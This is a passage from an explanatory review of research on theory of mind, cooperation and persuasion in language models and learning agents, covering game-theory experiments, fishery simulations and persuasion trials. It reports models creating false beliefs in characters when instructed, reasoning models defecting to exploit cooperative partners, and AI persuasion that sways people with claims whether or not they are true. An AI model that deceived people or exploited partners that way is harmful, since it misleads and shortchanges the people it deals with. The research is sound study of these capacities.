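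*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result, using more closely matched tests of the two abilities. In one test, a model had to get someone to hold a particular belief without talking them into it. For example, the goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model could send both of them into the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Liam, like Maxi, would then have a false belief because he didn't see the move. For comparison, the researchers gave the models stories in which such events had already happened and asked who believed what. A model passed a story only if it answered every question about it correctly.

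| Tasks involving false beliefs (%) | Answered all questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

Three of the four models were much better at answering than at acting, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It also failed the questions in 74 tasks where it produced the right beliefs, so answering isn't always easier than acting. Machines that learn from text therefore don't always have a gap between stating a belief and using it.

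GPT-5 was also the only one of the six models tested to do better than the 40 human participants, who were recruited online. The comparison is rough because the people used a click-and-drag display and the models used text. People's scores varied less from one setting to another, such as a hotel or a military base, which suggests that people relied less on the details of the story. The characters in these tasks also went wherever the model sent them, which real people might not do.

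GPT-5, released in August 2025, has had no caregivers or playmates, so a learner can evidently acquire a good deal of skill at reasoning about what others believe without them. Text alone may not have been enough, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to reason through problems. Researchers can best isolate the effect of text in models whose training they can inspect, but those models are much weaker.

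The tests also don't show how a model will use this skill, because the researchers told the models which beliefs to produce, true or false. All the models, like the people, did better with true beliefs, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. But false beliefs are harder to produce, because the model has to keep the character from seeing the truth, so the difference isn't evidence of honesty.

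### A tailor, a surgeon and an opponent

Other tests from 2026 use no stories, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar plot. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model have to choose the same word from a list without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, "stitches" suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's job, he should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

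Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, did so in only 20–30% of games. That is better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick "scalpel" once in 16 games. In a typical mistake, the tailor forgot that the surgeon didn't know what the tailor's job was.

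When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. This may not be a failure of understanding, because two people might not both settle on "bicycle", and Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people on the game. Playing with a copy of itself also helps a model, because the two are likely to share habits.

Competitive games are a better test of whether a model can keep up with someone who is trying to predict it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. A program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adjusting to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it faced three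 programs: one that didn't model the player, one that predicted the player's moves, and one that also accounted for the player's predictions of its own moves. GPT-5 adapted to each and did better than the people.

Weaker models earned more in the employee game when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, and its predictions were right more often than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were wrong more often than right. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so a player can earn more by becoming less predictable, without understanding the opponent any better.

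## How language models behave with partners

GPT-5 can keep up with an opponent who is trying to predict it, but that doesn't show how it would treat a partner. To find out, researchers have language models play games in which a model can work with a partner or profit at the partner's expense.

### A partner who takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games against each other. In each round, the models were told the payoffs and the results so far, and chose between two options by answering with one letter, F or J. A model's score was its points as a share of the most it could have won if its partner had played entirely for its benefit. GPT-4, the best of the five, scored 99% in games where one outcome was best for both players, 87% in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 80% in games where the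 players gain by matching but prefer different options.

The best-known matching game is the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers programmed a partner to alternate, starting with GPT-4's favourite. The table shows how GPT-4 usually played and how it played when the researchers had it predict the partner's move first. GPT-4's points come first in each pair.

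| Round | Partner | GPT-4 | Points | GPT-4, predicting first | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football | Football | 10, 7 | Football | 10, 7 |
| 2 | Ballet | Football | 0, 0 | Football | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Football | Football | 10, 7 | Football | 10, 7 |
| 4 | Ballet | Football | 0, 0 | Football | 0, 0 |
| 5 | Football | Football | 10, 7 | Football | 10, 7 |
| 6 | Ballet | Football | 0, 0 | Ballet | 7, 10 |
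| 7–10 | Alternates | Football | 20, 14 | Alternates | 34, 34 |
| Total | | | 50, 35 | | 71, 65 |

Taking turns from the start would have earned each player 85 points. GPT-4 lost points too by not taking turns, so selfishness can't explain its behavior. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's moves, it predicted them correctly from the fifth round. When it watched two others play the same game, it predicted correctly from the third. Like the models that could tell Mary was unaware of the mould, GPT-4 could predict the moves but didn't use those predictions until prompted.

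The prompt also helped with human partners. Among 195 people who played GPT-4, those who faced the version that predicted first matched it more often, scored higher and were more likely to think it was a person. Some later models need less help. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly in this game, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to coordinate.

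GPT-4 scored highly in the prisoner's dilemma by playing selfishly. In each round, both players got 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. One programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game, so it finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. If it had forgiven the first defection and kept cooperating, it would have had 72 points and its partner 82.

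GPT-4 did what a selfish player who knows when the game will end should do. But its apparent selfishness was easy to change. It began to cooperate again when the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. One test was a social dilemma called the public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and decide whether to put them into a common project, which doubles the points and divides them equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, so she always ends up with 50 fewer than if she had kept them. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

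The instructions explained these rules, gave the model no goal, and described everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain. Each model played a single round 100 times.

| Times the model cooperated, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
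| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

In every pair compared, cooperation was lower with reasoning than without it. The drop was very large for OpenAI's and Google's models, but OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o may differ in much more than reasoning. The drop was small for Claude, where the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

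Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps, and with 15 steps it cooperated only 33% of the time. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last step in their example was to "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a plan will cooperate less.

When the researchers put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by keeping its points while they contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less as well. Groups of only GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of only o1.

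*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, players chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. The instructions again left out any goal. Out of 20 tokens a round, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. They enforced cooperation mostly by punishing each other, whereas the models used rewards more than punishments.

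Even here, more reasoning didn't always reduce cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

The most generous models may also have misunderstood the game. Llama once wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", but a player in a group of seven gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes. Llama also mentioned hoping for rewards from the others, so its reasoning wasn't entirely wrong, but this is hardly evidence of generosity. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the player and the partner. Three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, always cooperated, but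 models without reasoning sometimes didn't. If a model sometimes refuses to cooperate even when cooperating is best for it, its cooperation in other games is weak evidence about its motives.

Results from newer models also cast doubt on reasoning as the main cause. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the games that measure cooperation, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time with or without reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability or size did. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, GPT-5.4 48.4% and the small GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

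These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the larger models faced only programmed opponents while the smaller ones also played each other. Still, the gap between the extremes is real, with Opus 4.6 cooperating 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

Last rounds give better evidence of motive, because cooperating then can't earn cooperation in return. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have taken into account that the round was the last. Following a rule about fairness would also produce this result. Gemini's behaviour is easier to interpret, because it stopped cooperating once it had nothing to gain, which suggests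 skill without cooperative motivation, at least in this game.

### Sharing a fishery

In many real dilemmas, people have to avoid using up something they share. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, puts language models in this position. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes rules of this kind, in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, every player privately chooses how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If fewer than five units are left, the stock collapses.

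If five players each catch 10 units a round, the remaining 50 double to 100, so each player can catch 120 units over the 12 rounds. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 double to only 50, and the players empty the lake in the second round. The instructions tell each player to maximise its own catch over the long run, so even a selfish player has reason to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

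Most models in the original GovSim nevertheless emptied the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Models can fail this way through a lack of cooperative skill, without any bad will. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, although it ought to help with this skill.

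In a newer version, five agents write laws for the fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Extended reasoning partly corrected this. But some of those laws would have removed a member from the group, and in the harshest setting the lake couldn't feed all five. An agent may vote against such a law out of concern for the member it would remove, so the fishery's collapse is a poor measure of how much the agents care about each other.

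Developers can give a system the memory it needs to keep a promise, but that memory also preserves its partners' past slights, which can make cooperation harder. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared models that could see the last two rounds of a public goods game with models that could see the last 80. With the longer record, cooperation fell from 83% to 46% for Llama 4 Scout and from 76% to 51% for Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in both conditions.

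### Advice from the previous generation

Children grow up among people who already have ways of getting along. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, put models in a situation a little like this. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired them up, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. No two players met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through its reputation. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, along with a short chain of earlier donations by others. The researchers instructed every player to end with as many units as possible.

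After each game, the richer half of the copies survived, and six new copies replaced the rest. Each new copy read the survivors' strategies before writing its own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in all five with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes rose and then crashed. The starting point may have mattered, since the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold of initial giving above which cooperation grows.

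The researchers then let donors give up some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Claude's groups became richer, although they hardly ever used this punishment. Gemini's groups punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

Claude's success doesn't show that selection favoured cooperators, because new players rewrote the advice they received. If Claude tends to make advice a little more generous each time, donations would rise regardless of which players survived. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) added a comparison in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models also had a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt when strategies competed in repeated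 prisoner's dilemmas.

Claude and GPT-4o had the same rules and the same chance to learn from successful elders, but their groups developed in opposite directions. As with the apes raised in human homes, what a learner gained from others depended on what it was like to begin with. The comparison is loose because the models themselves didn't learn, and only the written advice changed from one generation to the next.

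### Can a game predict anything else?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about these games. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer, which is to defect, or repeat the familiar lesson that cooperation is better for everyone. It may still recognise the game when the choices have neutral labels such as F and J, because the payoffs are visible. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how long the repeated game would last, partly because the models might have learned from the literature on it. Vallinder and Hughes warn that one model's training text may contain more about a particular game than another's.

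The points are also worth nothing to a model, which cannot spend them as a person could spend £10. When the instructions give no goal, the model has to infer whether the user wants it to win, to be kind or to solve an economics exercise. Reasoning models are trained heavily on problems with one correct answer, so they may be more likely to treat the game as an exercise. That would explain o1's results without assuming that it is greedy.

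Results often don't carry over from one game to another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita's experiment and cooperated almost always in *The Memory Curse*. But in Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22% after a partner defected. Results also don't carry over reliably to a company's next model. Cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash.

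Some results may be measurement errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which corrects its own first release, warns that reasoning models can reach their output limit before answering. Researchers who don't notice this may mistake a missing answer for a choice.

Li and Shirado cite research in which people who gave more in one game also tended to give more in others and to be more helpful in real life. But small changes in the rules can matter a lot. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people became less generous when they could take money from the other player as well as give it. Affonso notes that nobody has tested whether the differences between models persist in ordinary negotiations with real money at stake. Until someone does, the games are useful mainly for showing that fluent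 models can treat the same partner very differently.

### Two halves of a puzzle

Many joint tasks involve no temptation. The partners want the same result but know different things, so they have to talk. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles of this kind, with 100 conversations of up to 30 turns for each puzzle. They later repeated the puzzles with extra advice in the agents' instructions.

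| Puzzle | What each agent has | Solved | Solved with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | One sees four abstract shapes in order, the other has to reproduce them | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |

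The pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles overall. People succeed about 70–96% of the time on related tasks, but those tasks differ enough to make the comparison rough.

Hernandez and Wilson used GPT-4o to list the mistakes in each conversation and grouped them into six types: misreading the picture, poor spatial reasoning, losing track of progress, ignoring feedback, failing to check results and unclear communication. Ignoring feedback was the clearest sign of failure, occurring in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. In one conversation, an agent submitted a sequence of symbols, was told that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then went back to the first. In another, the checking tool reported one remaining error, and both agents decided that the tool was broken.

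People working together tend to overestimate how much their partner sees and knows. These agents sometimes had the opposite problem and gave way to a partner who disagreed, even when they were right. An agreeable partner isn't necessarily useful, because someone who can see a wall that their partner can't should insist that it is there.

The extra advice was to treat guesses as guesses, change strategy after two failures and ask specific questions. It raised the overall success rate to 70.5%. The researchers didn't compare it with general advice such as "be careful", so the gain may not come from targeting these mistakes. Either way, the agents evidently had some skill they hadn't been using, as GPT-4 did in the Battle of the Sexes.

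GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and some of its errors came from misreading pictures, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models. They do show that cooperation can fail even when neither agent has a reason to cheat, since both were instructed to solve the puzzle and still often failed.

### Better than champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models have overtaken experts at one social skill, persuasion. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic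 did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally the AI sent nearly 300 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

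Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how many claims it can make. Its social skill seems to matter too, since even at human speed it did as well as champion debaters who had trained against it. It had to respond to each person's objections and keep the conversation going, and it learned to do this without growing up among others, though it did learn from the writing of people who had.

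The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People also rated Claude as more empathetic. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, only 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect remained, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

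Persuasion differs from cooperation because the persuader and the listener need not share a goal. In these experiments, the researchers chose what the AI should argue for. An AI that raised money for children could use the same skill to raise it for a fake charity. Listeners would have had little protection, because the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved whether or not the claims were true, and people were barely better than chance at telling when a partner had made things up.

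The man who phoned the retired teacher had to work on one victim at a time and sound convincing throughout. An AI system with the same skill could hold thousands of such conversations at once. It could also help two neighbours settle a dispute about a fence, because a mediator too has to know what each side believes and what might change their minds.

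## Artificial agents that learn among other agents

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people and games before they play a game, but many other artificial agents start with no text. Designers give some of these agents a motive and a model of other minds, and leave others to learn from rewards and from the agents around them. Comparing these agents helps show what an agent can learn by being among others and what it must already have in order to learn it.

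### An agent built to reciprocate

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) describe an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about a partner's payoff to the extent that it believes the partner cares about others in the same way. If Ben is such an agent and Ann is his partner, his utility is

*U* = *R*(Ben) + *B* × *R*(Ann)

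where *R* is a player's payoff and *B* is the probability, in Ben's view, that Ann is a Reciprocator too. *B* does the same job as the weight *w* in the prisoner's dilemma, but it changes as Ben learns about Ann.

Ben starts with *B* at one half. In the simplest version, he divides the other half equally between two types. A Selfish player cares only about its own payoff, and an Altruist values everyone's payoff as much as its own, whatever the others do. After each of Ann's actions, Ben updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. He multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to act as she did, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

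In an example game, a player can either pay 1 to give the other player 3, or keep the money. Players do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. If Ann moves first and is a Reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 to her, so she should give. An Altruist should also give, and a Selfish player should keep. If Ann keeps, Ben multiplies his prior probabilities that she is a Reciprocator, an Altruist or Selfish (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) by each type's chance of keeping (0.1, 0.1 and 0.9). He divides the results, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.225, by their total of 0.3 to get new probabilities of 17%, 8% and 75%. Giving to Ann is now worth −1 + 3 × 0.17 to Ben, or about −0.5, so he keeps his money.

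Ben interprets the same refusal from Ann differently if he moved first and kept by mistake. A Reciprocator who saw him do that would think he was probably selfish and would keep as well, so Ann's refusal no longer counts against her.

| Ben's belief that Ann is | At the start | Ann keeps, moving first | Ann keeps after Ben kept | Ann gives after Ben kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Reciprocator | 50% | 17% | 64% | 17% |
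| An Altruist | 25% | 8% | 4% | 75% |
| Selfish | 25% | 75% | 32% | 8% |
| What Ben does next | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Keeps |

The last column shows a drawback of the design. When Ann gives to Ben although he gave her nothing, he concludes that she is probably an Altruist and stops giving to her. The formula puts weight only on the payoffs of other Reciprocators, so Ben will exploit an Altruist, accepting her gifts indefinitely and returning nothing. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors call the agent a "parochial cooperator".

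To judge Ann's refusal, Ben also has to know what she thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on. The researchers avoid this regress by assuming that both players have seen the same events and both know this. In effect, they build in something like the joint attention that Tomasello and Carpenter describe in infants.

### How the Reciprocator fared

The researchers ran tournaments in which players occasionally switched to another player's type, usually a more successful one. In one kind of tournament, the options and payoffs changed with every decision. Selfish players won when each pair met only once or twice, but the Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met three times or more. When pairs met nine times, it stayed ahead of the Selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

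The Reciprocator also competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known strategies. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Forgiver answers a defection with a single defection and then cooperates again. Without the Reciprocator, players who always defected won under most conditions. The most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver when they took turns. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common type in nearly every condition tested. The simpler strategies stopped working once more than 10% of moves were mistakes. The Reciprocator kept working at two to three times that rate, because it weighs one defection against everything else it has seen a partner do. Players who always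 defected still won when games were very short or mistakes very frequent.

It can also use reputation. When players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, Reciprocators again did best, as long as enough of those dealings were visible. Reciprocators were much more sensitive to errors of perception than to errors of action. If players misread about 7.5% of what they saw, Selfish players took over, presumably because the Reciprocators no longer had the shared view of events that their design depends on.

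So an agent can cooperate without language or a childhood if its designers supply the motive and the model of other minds. The Reciprocator's designers also gave it a list of every type of player in the tournament, which did not include a swindler who behaves well until the stakes are high. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for someone who has to keep up the act for good, but the man who phoned the retired teacher had to keep it up only until evening. They also suggest that the benefits of cooperation could have driven the evolution of theory of mind, as the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis would predict. Their tournaments are weak evidence for this, because selection acted only on finished designs, which doesn't show how such a mind could evolve step by step.

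### Why other learners make better problems

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment, so each has to adapt to others that are also changing.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains why this might matter for intelligence. Its example is a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places white stones, the task becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years, because each improvement by one player sets the other a new problem. The paper calls the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum,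 because no teacher has to design it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered opening patterns that human experts use and later dropped some of them for better ones.

The problems don't always get harder. In rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without learning anything new. Good training programs therefore have agents play against many of their own earlier versions as well as the latest one. In a later article, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) concede that arms races between two opponents eventually run out of new strategies. Copying others has a limit too, because if inventing things takes a lot of effort, imitators do better than inventors until there is little new to imitate.

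Cooperation also creates new problems. Villagers who share a pasture may agree to punish anyone who grazes too many animals, but each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. If they hire a watchman, they have to make sure he does his job. In experiments that Edward Hughes and others published in 2018, some artificial agents also learned to punish those that took too much from a common resource. But the designers had built a penalty for unequal outcomes into the agents' rewards, so learning among other agents did not produce this behaviour by itself.

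Leibo and his co-authors' argument is about how agents gain ability. Humphrey's arms race between group mates would also count as an autocurriculum, and playing against itself taught AlphaGo Zero only how to win.

### Copying an expert who then leaves

Agents can also get answers from others around them. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents in a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for a mistake. The order changed between episodes, and nobody told the agent what it was. With five spheres, the agent had a one in 12 chance of guessing correctly. An expert, which was a simple program that knew the order, was present for part of the time and then disappeared.

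The researchers measured how much an agent got from the expert by comparing three scores: with the expert there throughout (*F*), with the expert there for the first half (*H*), and alone (*A*). If *E* is the expert's own score, the measure is

½ × (*F* − *A*)/*E* + ½ × (*H* − *A*)/*E*

An agent that can only follow has *F* = *E*, *H* = *E*/2 and *A* = 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the order gets 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert performs equally well in all three cases, so it gets 0.

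In a simple landscape with four spheres, the agents went through all these stages. At first they wandered and learned little. Then they followed the expert, and the measure rose to 0.75. Next they began to remember the route after the expert had gone, and the measure approached 1. Finally it fell back toward 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order by experiment. They did better than the expert, which wasted time going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert never reached this stage. They learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because most of their guesses lost points. The agents that trained with an expert therefore learned something in company that they later used alone, much as Vygotsky thought children come to do by themselves what they first did with others.

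The agent learned something useful from the expert only when it had both memory and an extra training signal for predicting where the expert was. Without that signal, it treated the expert as background noise. The researchers compare the signal to babies' tendency to pay special attention to other people from very early on.

Trained agents could also copy a human player, though the researchers tested only one, a member of their own team. When an order could be followed in either direction, the agents chose the expert's direction in every completed round of 1,000 trials. They copied an expert just as closely when it demonstrated a wrong order, and kept repeating that order after the expert had left. They had trained only with near-perfect experts, so they had never needed to learn when not to copy one. Many children in the sticker game also copied a choice that left them with fewer stickers.

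The agent learned by following the expert, but the two were not cooperating, because they had separate rewards and the expert gained nothing from being followed. This learning is closer to what the narrow cultural intelligence hypothesis describes.

### Choosing when to watch

A better learner would ask whether an expert is worth copying. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) model this decision in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*. The player in their game has to reach a treasure chest that may be behind a coloured barrier. Passing the barrier requires an amulet that only one of several wizards has. Another character knows which wizard has it but may be after a different chest. On each turn, the player either moves or watches that character take a step.

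The model compares how many steps the player would take on average by setting off now and by watching the other character first. Suppose setting off now would take 12. If the other character needs the same amulet, three steps of watching will show where it is and leave six to go, for a total of nine. If it doesn't, the player will have wasted three steps and still have 12 to go, for a total of 15. With a 60% chance that the other character needs the same amulet, watching first takes an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 15 = 11.4 steps, so the player should watch. With a 40% chance, it takes 12.6, so the player should set off now. The model estimates these chances by finding which goals and beliefs would best explain the other character's movements.

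Across four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with how long they actually watched at 0.90 to 0.95. In the simplest experiment, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.66 when the researchers removed the model's reasoning about goals and beliefs, and to 0.06 when they removed its comparison of costs. People therefore seem to use theory of mind to decide whom to learn from, as well as to understand what they see. But the researchers wrote this ability into the model, as Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors did with the Reciprocator. Bhoopchand and his co-authors expect that agents could learn to be selective if they trained with both good and bad experts.

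### A school based on child psychology

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) turns ideas from Tomasello and the psychologist Jerome Bruner into training tasks. An agent moves around a small grid and tries to get an apple, usually with the help of a partner whose behaviour the researchers scripted. Several tasks copy experiments with children.

In the pointing task, the apple is hidden and the partner points to one of two objects, such as boxes or levers. Children of 14 months can use such a gesture to find a toy. Agents trained with five kinds of object chose correctly 95.2% of the time. The researchers then tested them with two doors. The agents already knew how to open a door but had never seen anyone point to one, and they chose correctly only 45.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They had apparently learned what to do when someone points to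 a box or a lever without learning what pointing is for.

Another task tests whether an agent learns its partner's role by playing its own. One player pushes a marble across the room, and the other pushes it on to a machine that produces apples. In a similar experiment, children who had played one role learned the other faster, and apes did not. The agents did not learn faster either. Those that had played the second role with a partner learned the first role slightly more slowly than agents that had practised with the marble alone. Training on six more joint tasks removed this disadvantage without making them faster than the other agents.

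Bruner's idea of scaffolding worked better. He observed that an adult who helps a child build a pyramid of blocks does the hard parts at first and gradually hands them over. To get an apple, the agents had to make eye contact with a partner, say "Help, please" and then follow hints such as "warm" and "cold". Agents that began with easier versions of the task mastered it, while those that trained only on the full task never did. They learned faster when the partner fetched the apple for them in the easiest versions. However, starting with easy tasks also helps machines learn things that have nothing to do with people. The scaffolding was also cruder than a parent's, because all the easier versions disappeared at once when the agent reached a set success rate.

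Kovač and his co-authors also tried language models on a task in which the partner names the colour of the right box. After five example episodes, GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 tests, but only 55% when the examples had involved other objects. The models date from 2023 and had no chance to reason before acting, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The reinforcement learning results are limited because the partners followed scripts, had no goals and did not learn. The agents therefore practised with social signals but had little experience of living among others.

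### What a polite request can lead to

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) simulated an agent with a body whose health only declines, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero. In each encounter, a partner asks it a question, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but still appeal, or stay silent. If the partner then protects it, the agent avoids most of the damage from that encounter.

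In one simulated society, partners usually protected an agent that answered polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an offer of exchange. In another, partners usually protected an agent that did the reverse. New agents had no preference, but after 60 encounters agents from the two societies had learned opposite habits. Agents in a third society, where style made no difference, developed no common habit. In later encounters, 69% of the agents' answers suited their society, compared with 48% when the researchers made the agents ignore both the style of the request and who was asking. Agents could also learn that a particular partner was an exception to the local rule, which lengthened their lives by about three encounters.

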